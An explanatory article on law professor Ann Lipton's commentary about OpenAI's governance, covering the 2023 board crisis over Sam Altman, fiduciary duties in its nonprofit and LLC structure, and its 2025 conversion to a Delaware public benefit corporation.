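# Ann Lipton on OpenAI's board crisis and corporate structure

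## Who is Ann Lipton, and how was OpenAI organised in 2023?

Ann M. Lipton is an American professor of corporate law who has commented in the press on OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, since November 2023. She studies the law governing who controls a company and whose interests its managers must serve. OpenAI is an unusual case because in 2023 a charity controlled a business in which Microsoft and other investors had put billions of dollars. On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five days later it agreed to take him back. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit.

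### Lipton's career and subjects

Lipton graduated from Harvard Law School in 2000 and clerked for a federal judge and then for Justice David Souter of the US Supreme Court. She then practised in New York for more than ten years, specialising in plaintiff-side securities and corporate litigation, according to her University of Colorado Law School biography. The plaintiffs are mostly investors who accuse a company or its directors of misleading or short-changing them. According to her CV, also held by the school, she worked at three law firms between 2002 and 2013 and spent part of 2006 at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the securities markets. She began teaching at Duke in 2013, moved to Tulane in 2015 and joined Colorado in August 2025. When the board fired Altman, she was a visitor at the University of Chicago, teaching a course on mergers and acquisitions.

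Three subjects recur in Lipton's publications: shareholder primacy, corporate control and Delaware law. Shareholder primacy is the rule or belief that directors of an ordinary corporation must run it for the financial benefit of its shareholders, and she has written at least three pieces with the phrase in the title. She wrote about corporate control in *The Three Faces of Control* (2022). Delaware is the state where most large American companies incorporate and where OpenAI's founders incorporated the charity. Although she spent a decade suing on behalf of investors, she seems to think that other people's interests count too, and she titled a 2020 article *Not Everything Is About Investors*. Reporters have also repeatedly consulted her about Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose co-founder resigned in 2025 over a dispute with its owner, Unilever. That case has since become a point of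 comparison for AI companies. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a critical study of how OpenAI and its rival Anthropic govern themselves, thanks Lipton, among others, for comments.

Her CV records four press articles about OpenAI that quote her. Politico's *OpenAI and the future of the corporation* appeared on 27 November 2023, within a week of Altman's return. Reuters quoted her in December 2024 on the company's plans for a new for-profit structure, and the Financial Times quoted her in February 2025 on a bid of about $100 billion for OpenAI by a group led by Elon Musk. In the fourth, Sherwood News' *Who's the real winner when OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation*, from May 2025, she explains what directors owe to whom in different kinds of company. The views attributed to her below come mainly from that interview. She also writes regularly for the Business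 Law Prof Blog, but her CV lists those contributions only as "assorted posts".

### The entities

While most coverage of the crisis was about Altman, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* focuses on the charity, on the grounds that everything else in the group existed to advance the charity's legal purposes. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it had raised about $130 million of its $1 billion goal, and its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff.

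Their solution was a company that could take investors' money while staying under the charity's control. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company because it limited how much each investor could earn. It began as a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner manages the business and limited partners contribute money without managing it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were the limited partners. Each limited partner signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

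By November 2023, a chain of limited liability companies (LLCs) had replaced the partnership. An LLC is governed mainly by a contract among its members, called the operating agreement, which in Delaware can waive the managers' duties to investors. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the chain in September 2025, shortly before the conversion. The main entities were the same two years earlier.

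The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top of the structure. It controlled the business through OpenAI GP LLC, which it wholly owned. The nonprofit, the employees and most of the investors held their financial interests through a separate holding company, which was the majority owner of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company in its 2023 form. Microsoft held a minority economic interest directly in OpenAI Global.

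| Entity | Who chose its managers | Who received its profits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) | Its own directors, who elected the board | Nobody: its money had to serve the charitable purpose |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit, as sole owner | The nonprofit |
| Holding company | The nonprofit; employees and investors had no vote on its board | Employees and investors up to their caps, the nonprofit above them |
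| OpenAI Global, LLC (the capped-profit company) | OpenAI GP LLC, and through it the nonprofit's board | The holding company and Microsoft, with returns above the caps going to the nonprofit |

The nonprofit's board therefore controlled every company below it, regardless of what share of the profits others had bought.

Microsoft, the clearest example, pledged $1 billion in 2019 and put in another $10 billion after the release of ChatGPT, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review. Fortune (2023) put its total investment at $13 billion by the time of the firing. Microsoft got no board seat in return. The exact size of its share was not public. The company disclosure statements collected on KidzSearch's *OpenAI corporate structure* describe it only as a financial interest of "10% or more".

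The nonprofit itself was tiny by comparison. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, it reported two employees and year-end total assets of $22.7 million, which clearly does not reflect the market value of the business it controlled. Its board shrank from nine members at the start of 2023 to six by November. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Shivon Zilis, a technology executive, left in February, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, also left during that period.

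Three of the six directors worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Under rules OpenAI announced in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the business. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

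### The profit cap

For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the money they put in, so an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit. If the share came to $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

So a cap of 100 times gave the charity money only if the company succeeded on a scale very few companies reach. OpenAI openly expected this, writing in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

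OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor in advance, so the often-quoted figure of 100 times did not apply to everyone, and it expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that the first round included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation but not Microsoft, whose terms OpenAI kept private. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was by then in "single digits". At a cap of, say, five times, the same $10 million could return no more than $50 million, and the nonprofit's share would begin far sooner. Outsiders could not work out how much the nonprofit stood to gain overall, because that depended on private contracts.

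### Fiduciary duty in a charity without owners

The people at the top of this structure had fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty for an organisation and its purpose or owners. Care means, roughly, that directors inform themselves and deliberate before they decide, and loyalty means that they put the organisation ahead of their own interests. These duties are no looser for a charity's directors. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), a law firm's commentary on the affair, explains that Delaware applies largely the same corporate statute to nonprofit and for-profit corporations. It also cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court measured nonprofit directors' duties by standards that courts had developed for business corporations.

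Lipton told Sherwood News that in an ordinary corporation "the legal obligation is to always put shareholders first". A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose instead.

OpenAI worded that purpose in different ways. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, relies on the charity's articles of incorporation. These give the purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The letter stresses that building AGI is not itself the mission. But in its 2023 tax return, which Altman signed, OpenAI said its mission was to "build" general-purpose AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".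 A director following the first wording might have good reason to slow the company down. That is harder to justify under the second, though the word "safely" leaves some room for it.

Shareholders who dislike what a board has done can usually vote the directors out or sue them for breach of duty. Nobody outside OpenAI's boardroom could do either. A Delaware nonprofit may have members, who vote much as shareholders do, but the only members of OpenAI, Inc. were its serving directors. As members, the directors elected the board and approved changes to the governing documents and certain large transactions.

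Investors in the companies further down the structure had bought a share of profits but owned no part of the charity, so they could not sue its directors as owners either. Karen Brenner of New York University told Fortune during the crisis that the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally". Legal experts in Reuters' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* (2023) similarly said that few people could force the charity to change how it governed itself, and that the head of Microsoft was not one of them. The main outside check came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the state officials who enforce charity law.

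### 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman and announced it in a blog post, writing that it had concluded after a review that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to the legal scholars Fan and Nguyen, Brockman took no part in the meeting, so Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner made the decision. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but kept him on as an employee; he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, learned of the firing about a minute before the public did.

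**Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November.** Altman and the board negotiated over his possible return but did not reach an agreement. Late on Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. The charity's tax return lists Sunday, not Friday, as the end of Altman's service.

On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. OpenAI's employees began signing a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. Nearly all of the roughly 700 staff eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. In an interview that evening, Nadella said "surprises are bad" and called for changes in OpenAI's governance.

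**Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November.** Overnight the two sides agreed in principle that Altman would return as chief executive under a new initial board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the firing to keep a seat. The handover took another week. According to the tax return, Shear's term ended and Altman's second began on 29 November. Altman returned without his seat on the board.

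## Why could OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman but not make it last?

The four directors who dismissed Altman had the legal power to do so, and hardly anyone could have challenged them in court. But they did not control the staff, computers or money the company needed to survive the decision.

Lipton described the general problem in May 2025, when she told Sherwood News that OpenAI's behaviour would ultimately depend on "whether they can get investment doing what they're doing", and that it would have to show investors a hefty return "no matter what form they pick". She was discussing the planned conversion, not the firing, and she spoke only of investment. In November 2023 the employees' threat to leave probably influenced the board more than anything the investors did. Her explanation still accounts for much of what happened, because one investor, Microsoft, made that threat believable.

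### What the directors owed, and to whom

Directors of a charity like OpenAI's nonprofit have the ordinary duties of care and loyalty, plus a duty that business directors don't have. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a case about a family's charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that because the foundation existed for a limited charitable purpose, the people who controlled it had "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

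At OpenAI the two halves of that duty could conflict. The charity's most valuable asset by far was its control of the company and its claim on profits above the caps. Advancing the charity's goals might require the directors to slow the company down or replace its leader, and either step could destroy much of that asset's value. Foley & Lardner suggested that the unusual structure and the public statements about the mission may have complicated the duty of loyalty when the board decided to fire Altman.

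Courts give directors broad discretion in such decisions. Under the business judgment rule, if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in the outcome and acted in good faith, a judge presumes that their decision was proper and does not ask whether it was wise. Choosing the chief executive is an ordinary use of this discretion. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024), the board is legally responsible for the conduct of the business, and the chief executive acts as its delegate. Mark Franco, a lawyer at Rimon (2026), likewise says that nonprofit boards generally have broad discretion over executive leadership.

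So the directors did not have to prove that Altman had broken a rule or that a product was dangerous. Toner has never claimed that a safety incident led to the firing. In December 2023, she told the Wall Street Journal that the reason was a lack of trust (Fortune, 2023). In a May 2024 podcast, she said that after years of innocuous-sounding explanations, all four directors had concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them (Fortune, 2024). According to techyes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*, her examples included that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes.

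This is one side's account, but if the directors believed it, they had a good legal reason to act. Directors can't meet their duty of care without reliable information, and this board got most of its information through the chief executive. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

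### Did the people running the LLC owe any duties?

The law was different further down the structure because the business was an LLC. Lipton told Sherwood News that the people in charge of an LLC have "no fiduciary obligations of any kind", which is too strong as a general statement of Delaware law.

Under section 18-1104 of Delaware's LLC Act, the ordinary rules of law and equity, including those on fiduciary duties, apply where the Act is silent. The legislature added the reference to fiduciary duties in 2013, after judges had disagreed about whether managers owed any by default. Unless the members agree otherwise, an LLC's managers owe it duties of care and loyalty, much as a corporation's directors would.

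Section 18-1101 then lets the members expand, restrict or eliminate the duties in their operating agreement. They cannot eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a narrow rule that stops one party from exploiting a gap in the contract to defeat what everyone had evidently agreed. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a study of how AI companies try to build public purposes into their legal form, Weiss (2026) writes that managers' duties in an LLC can be "easily modified or even eliminated", a point Lipton's remark omits.

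OpenAI seems to have modified the default duties. In a second letter, published in May 2025, Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the open letter to the attorneys general, said the operating agreement had put the charitable mission first. Lawfare quotes the agreement as giving the company's duty to the mission precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The people who ran the LLC were therefore obligated to the mission rather than to the investors.

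That makes Lipton's remark more reasonable than it first looks. She was explaining why OpenAI wanted to become a corporation, and she thought the LLC form made it harder to raise money and recruit staff. An investor considering a multibillion-dollar stake wants to know what the managers owe to investors. OpenAI's managers owed them very little, and a duty to humanity is not much more useful to such an investor than no duty at all.

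The difference matters to the public, however. If nobody running the LLC had owed any duties, turning it into a public benefit corporation could only have added some. If the managers already had to put the mission first, the conversion would weaken that duty by making them balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain objected to the plan on this ground.

### If the board had let the company collapse

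Suppose the directors had refused to give way on Monday 20 November. They would have recorded their view that the company could not pursue the mission safely under Altman, and that the company's failure would serve the mission better than his return. The staff would have left, and the investors would have written their stakes down to zero, which according to Weiss some were already considering.

The directors could have defended this decision from OpenAI's own documents. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve safe and beneficial AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Both passages treat the company as a means that the charity might one day give up, though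 neither says that OpenAI should destroy itself to remove a chief executive.

**The investors** would have had the most to lose, but a weak legal case. They owned no part of the charity, so they could only have tried to sue the LLC's managers. But the operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, and OpenAI had warned them from the start that they could lose their money. The implied covenant of good faith probably would not have helped either, because it fills gaps in a contract, and this contract already addressed the risk that came true.

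As an investor, Microsoft was in the same position, but it also had commercial contracts with OpenAI, including a licence to its technology. If OpenAI had stopped fulfilling them, Microsoft could have sued for damages. But it would have been suing a business with no staff, and winning would not have put Altman back in charge.

Employees could have claimed unpaid wages and whatever else their contracts promised. Those who held a share of future profits were in roughly the same position as the investors. None of them had a legal say in who ran the company.

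That leaves Delaware's attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings would have had standing, the legal right to bring a lawsuit. She could have argued that the directors had a duty under *Oberly* to protect the charity's assets and had let the largest one disappear. The directors would have replied that the same sentence in *Oberly* required them to advance the charity's goals. A court would probably then have looked at how they decided, for example whether they had considered other successors or taken advice on what would happen to the technology, and a hurried process would have hurt their case more than the decision itself.

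No court had to rule on this, because the directors gave way. The threat of a lawsuit can hardly explain why they did, because the only party with a strong right to sue was a public official whose job was to protect the charity's purpose, and she had no reason to care whether investors got their money back.

### What the legal power did not cover

An employer cannot make people stay, and California, where most of OpenAI's staff were, refuses to enforce almost all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A contract was therefore unlikely to stop staff from following Altman if they wanted to.

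Ordinarily, a board might have waited to see how many of the employees who signed the letter would actually give up a well-paid job. But Microsoft's offer made resigning much less risky. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured employees that there would be jobs for all of them in Altman's new research group.

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale that would let them cash out part of their holdings, and no buyer would pay much for a share of a company that was falling apart. Restoring Altman was the obvious way to save the sale. Many employees may have signed the letter for other reasons, such as admiration for Altman or anger at directors who had told them almost nothing. But the letter is poor evidence about whether he deserved to be fired, since even employees who thought the board was right had a financial reason to sign.

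Microsoft's other source of power was its supply of money and computing. Weiss compares this with the way venture capital firms control young companies. These firms invest in stages, so a company running out of cash has to listen to them whether or not they have votes. Microsoft had no votes, but it had made a series of investment commitments over several years, and it provided the computing power OpenAI used to train its models. A valued founder can apply the same kind of pressure by threatening to leave.

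Weiss argues that such pressure works even on directors who care only about the public good. In his example, a young company is working on a product whose value to society is V. A safety feature would raise that value by 10 but make the product somewhat less profitable. Say that V is 50. The directors would like to release the safer version, worth 60. If the only available investor refuses to fund that version, they must choose between 50 and nothing, and directors who want to do the most good will take the 50. The investor can push them into any compromise that still leaves the product doing more good than harm.

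At OpenAI the directors' position was arguably worse than in this example, because if they had refused, the same researchers might have continued much the same work at Microsoft, where no charity would have had any control. A director who still distrusted Altman could have decided that he was less dangerous at OpenAI, under a new nonprofit board, than at Microsoft. The four directors may not have reasoned this way, and Weiss warns against drawing general conclusions from OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

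### Was the structure at fault, or the board?

Benjamin Leff, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the structure was legally sound. He wrote about the affair after Elon Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, and his argument starts from tax law. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which oversees charities' tax exemptions, is strict about excessive benefits to insiders and can penalise both the insider and the directors who knowingly approved them. Altman counted as an insider because he was chief executive and a director, but Microsoft didn't, because it had no formal control over the venture.

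The IRS is more lenient about benefits to outsiders. When a charity goes into business with a for-profit partner, the IRS mainly asks which of them controls the venture. It developed this test after a wave of mergers between nonprofit hospitals and for-profit hospital systems in the 1990s. If the charity has sufficient control, the IRS presumes that the venture serves the charity's purpose. OpenAI's lawyers designed its structure to pass this test, and Leff considers the board's authority to oust Altman "over Microsoft's obvious objection" the clearest evidence that it did.

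That evidence is weaker than Leff suggests. Microsoft had about a minute's notice, so it had no chance to object beforehand. The directors showed on Friday that they could act without Microsoft's knowledge, but they had to act against its wishes only over the following days, and they lasted until Tuesday night. Leff sees this difficulty and asks whether the control test pays too much attention to who sits on the board and too little to who really has the power, though he adds that the directors may simply have changed their minds about what was best. He still considers a board of disinterested directors the best model available.

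Other commentators blamed how the directors carried out the firing. Mass Law Blog's *OpenAI Board Should Have Consulted ChatGPT Before Firing Sam Altman* (2023) calls the episode a model of how not to fire a chief executive. Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, stress how much the board put at risk, including hundreds of highly skilled employees and billions of dollars in value. Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, separates the decision from its execution, but she also takes the board's defeat as a sign that ethics stood no chance against profit.

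Toner defended the secrecy in the podcast, saying the directors were sure that if Altman had any inkling of their plans, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine them before they could vote. That seems plausible given how quickly he gathered support afterwards, but it only explains why they kept quiet until Friday. Once Altman was out, they could have given the staff a proper explanation, but they offered little beyond the statement that he had not been consistently candid. They also went through two interim chief executives in three days. Employees had little reason to side with a board that would not explain itself over a leader they knew.

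Consulting Microsoft first might have calmed things down, but the charity was supposed to be able to act against its investors' wishes. If the board had asked its largest investor for permission, it would have given up some of that independence.

The most pessimistic view is that no board could have won. In *No one person should be trusted here*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes an analysis that called the structure "basically a time bomb" from 2019 onwards. Fortune (2023) attributes the analysis to its journalist Jeremy Kahn. OpenAI relied on one company for most of its cash and computing power, which in effect gave that company control without writing it into any document. Kahn wrote, before the outcome was known, that if Altman returned and the board resigned, it would prove that the structure had failed.

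Events mostly supported Kahn's argument, although D'Angelo kept his seat and the nonprofit kept legal control of the company. The argument is also about relying on a single supplier, a problem any organisation can have. A charity with several sources of computing power, or with employees who shared its directors' doubts about the chief executive, might have been able to wait out the crisis, but OpenAI had neither in November 2023. The directors handled the firing badly, and a better explanation might have kept some staff on their side, but they would still have needed Microsoft's computers the following week.

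The dismissal came up again in 2026, at the jury trial of Musk's challenge to OpenAI's restructuring. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports testimony that the nonprofit's board followed bad legal advice when it fired Altman. The experts in the article thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

Directors who followed a lawyer's mistaken advice would have had a legal defence, because Delaware's corporate statute protects directors who rely in good faith on advisers they have chosen with reasonable care. And on the central legal question, a lawyer who told them the board could dismiss its chief executive without asking anyone would have been right.

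## What changed when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation?

By late 2024 OpenAI needed far more money than when the board dismissed Altman, and its leaders proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Under the deal they completed in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), but the nonprofit kept control of it. Lipton commented three times during this process, and her view of the PBC form hardly changed. She thought it allows directors to put the mission ahead of profit but gives almost nobody the power to make them do so.

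### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that the capped-profit company would become a Delaware PBC and run the business itself. The nonprofit would give up control in return for shares, and independent financial advisers would help set the amount. It would then pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain later described the plan as an ordinary PBC beside an entirely separate nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety.

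Investors were the main reason for the plan. They had just invested $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation, on condition that OpenAI change its structure and remove the profit cap within two years, according to The News International's version of the Reuters report that quotes Lipton. OpenAI said that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

Lipton pointed out that the law requires a PBC's board only to "balance" its mission against profit. She thought the only reason to choose the form over any other was "the declaration to the public", since it had no real enforcement power behind it. In practice, she said, controlling shareholders decide how closely such a company sticks to its mission. Under the December plan, investors who had bought shares for the return would have made that decision.

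### Musk's bid for the nonprofit

In February 2025 Elon Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its controlling stake in the business. Musk was already suing to stop the conversion, and his company xAI competes with OpenAI. In The Irish Times' *Elon Musk-led consortium offers $100bn to take control of OpenAI* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times article, Lipton said "OpenAI doesn't have to sell", because the nonprofit still controlled the company and had to pursue its mission. She said Musk could use only "soft persuasive power".

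A hostile bidder normally appeals directly to the shareholders, either by offering to buy their shares or by asking them to vote in a new board. Neither works against a charity that has no shareholders and whose only voting members are its directors. Ghaffary and Metz (2025) reported in *‘OpenAI is not for sale’* that the directors unanimously rejected the offer four days after it arrived.

Musk's bid still mattered because it put a price on what the nonprofit was about to give up. People working on the conversion had discussed valuing the nonprofit at about $30 billion, less than a third of his offer. If the directors had then surrendered control for $30 billion of shares, an attorney general could have asked why they accepted so little. The bid was an imperfect benchmark, since a competitor might overpay to acquire a rival, and one person close to OpenAI called it a publicity stunt.

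It may also have influenced the final structure. Fortune (2025) reported that within days OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board as a defence against takeovers. Those rights would have let the nonprofit keep some control however few shares it held.

### The May 2025 reversal

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The business would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it and own a large share. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, would not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. In Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen dismissed the announcement as the status quo "with some changes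 around the margins".

Lipton gave her fullest account to Sherwood News the following week. She said a PBC's board has to consider the company's mission and the benefits to society as well as the shareholders, so it has no obligation "to always put shareholders first". Directors can still choose to advance the shareholders' interests, although "they're supposed to balance them". They can also further the mission "even when it would harm shareholders".

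Sherwood's example is a takeover offer from a larger technology company. Under the 1986 *Revlon* case, directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who decide to sell control of it generally have to seek the best price reasonably available. A PBC's directors could turn down the highest bidder because they expected it to be careless with the technology. Outside a sale the difference is smaller, because ordinary directors can usually defend spending on safety or charity as good for shareholders in the long run. The PBC form therefore gives directors some extra legal freedom, which is somewhat at odds with Lipton's remark in December that the public declaration was the only reason to choose it.

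Lipton thought the public benefit part mattered less to OpenAI than becoming a corporation. The capped-profit structure made it hard to offer employees the kind of stock that competitors offered. OpenAI's request for "conventional equity" supports her reading. So does the LLC's operating agreement, which already bound the company more tightly to its mission than the public benefit corporation form would.

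Lipton called the mechanism for holding a PBC to its mission "unbelievably weak". She said that left only public relations, and that OpenAI's need for investment would determine how it behaved.

### What Delaware law requires of a PBC

Lipton's description of the directors' duties matches the statute. Sections 362 and 365 of Delaware's corporation law require directors to balance three interests, but don't rank them or explain how to weigh them. In the Chicago Booth podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?*, the nonprofit-law scholar Rose Chan Loui describes the form as giving a corporation "permission to consider public goods". The law goes further and requires boards to consider the public benefit, though a board that did so carefully and chose profit every time would be hard to fault.

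Section 365 also protects directors. A balancing decision satisfies their fiduciary duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Someone who lost a job to OpenAI's products, for example, could not sue the directors for neglecting humanity's interests.

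Even a shareholder who won a lawsuit would probably not get damages. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a director's failure to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. The shareholder could usually get, at most, a court order requiring the board to change course.

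The reporting duty in section 366 is modest too. At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about its progress, and its own assessment of how it did. It does not have to publish the statement or have anyone check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. Sherwood's article says PBCs report every year, which is more often than Delaware law requires.

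Section 367 limits who can sue. To enforce the balancing duty in a private company, shareholders must own at least 2% of its shares, alone or together. If the company is worth $500 billion and all its shares have the same value, they need

2% × $500 billion = $10 billion of stock.

A thousand employees with $5 million of shares each would together hold only half of what they needed. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The $2 million figure applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million. For one worth $500 billion, that is one five-thousandth of the threshold for a private company of the same value.

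"Unbelievably weak" is a fair description of the statute while OpenAI is private. Only the nonprofit and a few very large investors could sue under it, and those investors have little reason to object to the company pursuing profit.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received shares worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). It held 26% of the company and Microsoft held 27%, according to the blog post *Musk vs. OpenAI Ends on a Technicality* (2026). The size and value of the Foundation's stake imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

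Investors now hold ordinary shares, with no cap on their profits. The Foundation gave up its claim on profits above the old caps and now owns about a quarter of the company regardless of how well it performs, plus a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This is probably better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders once imagined.

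Weiss argues that profit caps are often ineffective or easy to circumvent, especially when investors have strategic goals or can benefit indirectly. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in its own products, so it could gain from the partnership in ways that a cap on its returns would not limit.

Besides money, the nonprofit gave up exclusive control over AGI. Under the old arrangement, AGI would have belonged to the nonprofit once developed, a safeguard that Not For Private Gain warned would disappear by default in a PBC. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the deal, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer involved in that campaign, calls the change a "poignant loss" for the public.

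Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object to the conversion in return for commitments. Her office had reviewed the plans for more than a year and hired its own lawyers and financial adviser. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments.

The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, a power that a 26% shareholder would not normally have. The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

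The Foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's first chair under the deal is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the Foundation's board and attends the PBC's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI must give Jennings advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

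OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, would not also sit on the PBC's board. All the others can sit on both boards, which would leave them supervising themselves.

### Do the conditions answer Lipton's objection?

Lipton made her comments about PBCs in general, before these conditions existed. Since then, she and the investor Mike Levin have mostly discussed shareholder votes and lawsuits at listed companies such as Tesla and Starbucks on their podcast, *Shareholder Primacy*. But her earlier reasoning is a good way to test the deal.

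In December 2024 Lipton said that the controlling shareholders decide how seriously a PBC takes its mission. The October terms gave that control to a charity that has a legal duty to pursue the mission. By her argument, this should matter more than anything in the PBC statute. If the Foundation's directors think the PBC's board is neglecting the mission, they can replace that board without going to court. But the limits of such a power were obvious in November 2023, and the overlap between the boards makes its use less likely.

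The safety rule addresses a different weakness, which is that the duty to balance interests is vague. An ordinary PBC director has discretion to consider expected revenue when making a decision about a dangerous model, but a director bound by the safety rule would be breaking a clear rule by doing so. How much the rule restricts directors depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon surely does. Agreeing to ambitious revenue targets with investors probably doesn't, although the targets could make it much harder to delay a release later. A shareholder might also challenge the rule by arguing that a company can't tell its directors to ignore interests that the statute requires them to balance.

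The attorneys general can act without owning shares. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", a remark that Not For Private Gain quotes in its assessment of the deal. Whitmer sees the concessions as a significant win for oversight, at least compared with the "flagrant misappropriation" that OpenAI first proposed.

This is much better than the 2% rule. But an attorney general can only enforce a safety commitment if she finds out that someone has broken it, and the advance notice that Jennings secured covers changes in governance, not the board's everyday decisions about which models to release. So the October deal gives two bodies the power to enforce the mission, but one shares many directors with the company and the other must rely heavily on what the company tells it.

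### The courts and the planned share listing in 2026

Musk's lawsuit was the most ambitious private attempt to undo the conversion. He asked the court to reverse the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). The trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge could have rejected the advisory verdict, but the court dismissed the case the same day, including a claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

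The trial did not settle whether the conversion was lawful. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, point out that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission. For now, that leaves the attorneys general as the main outside enforcers.

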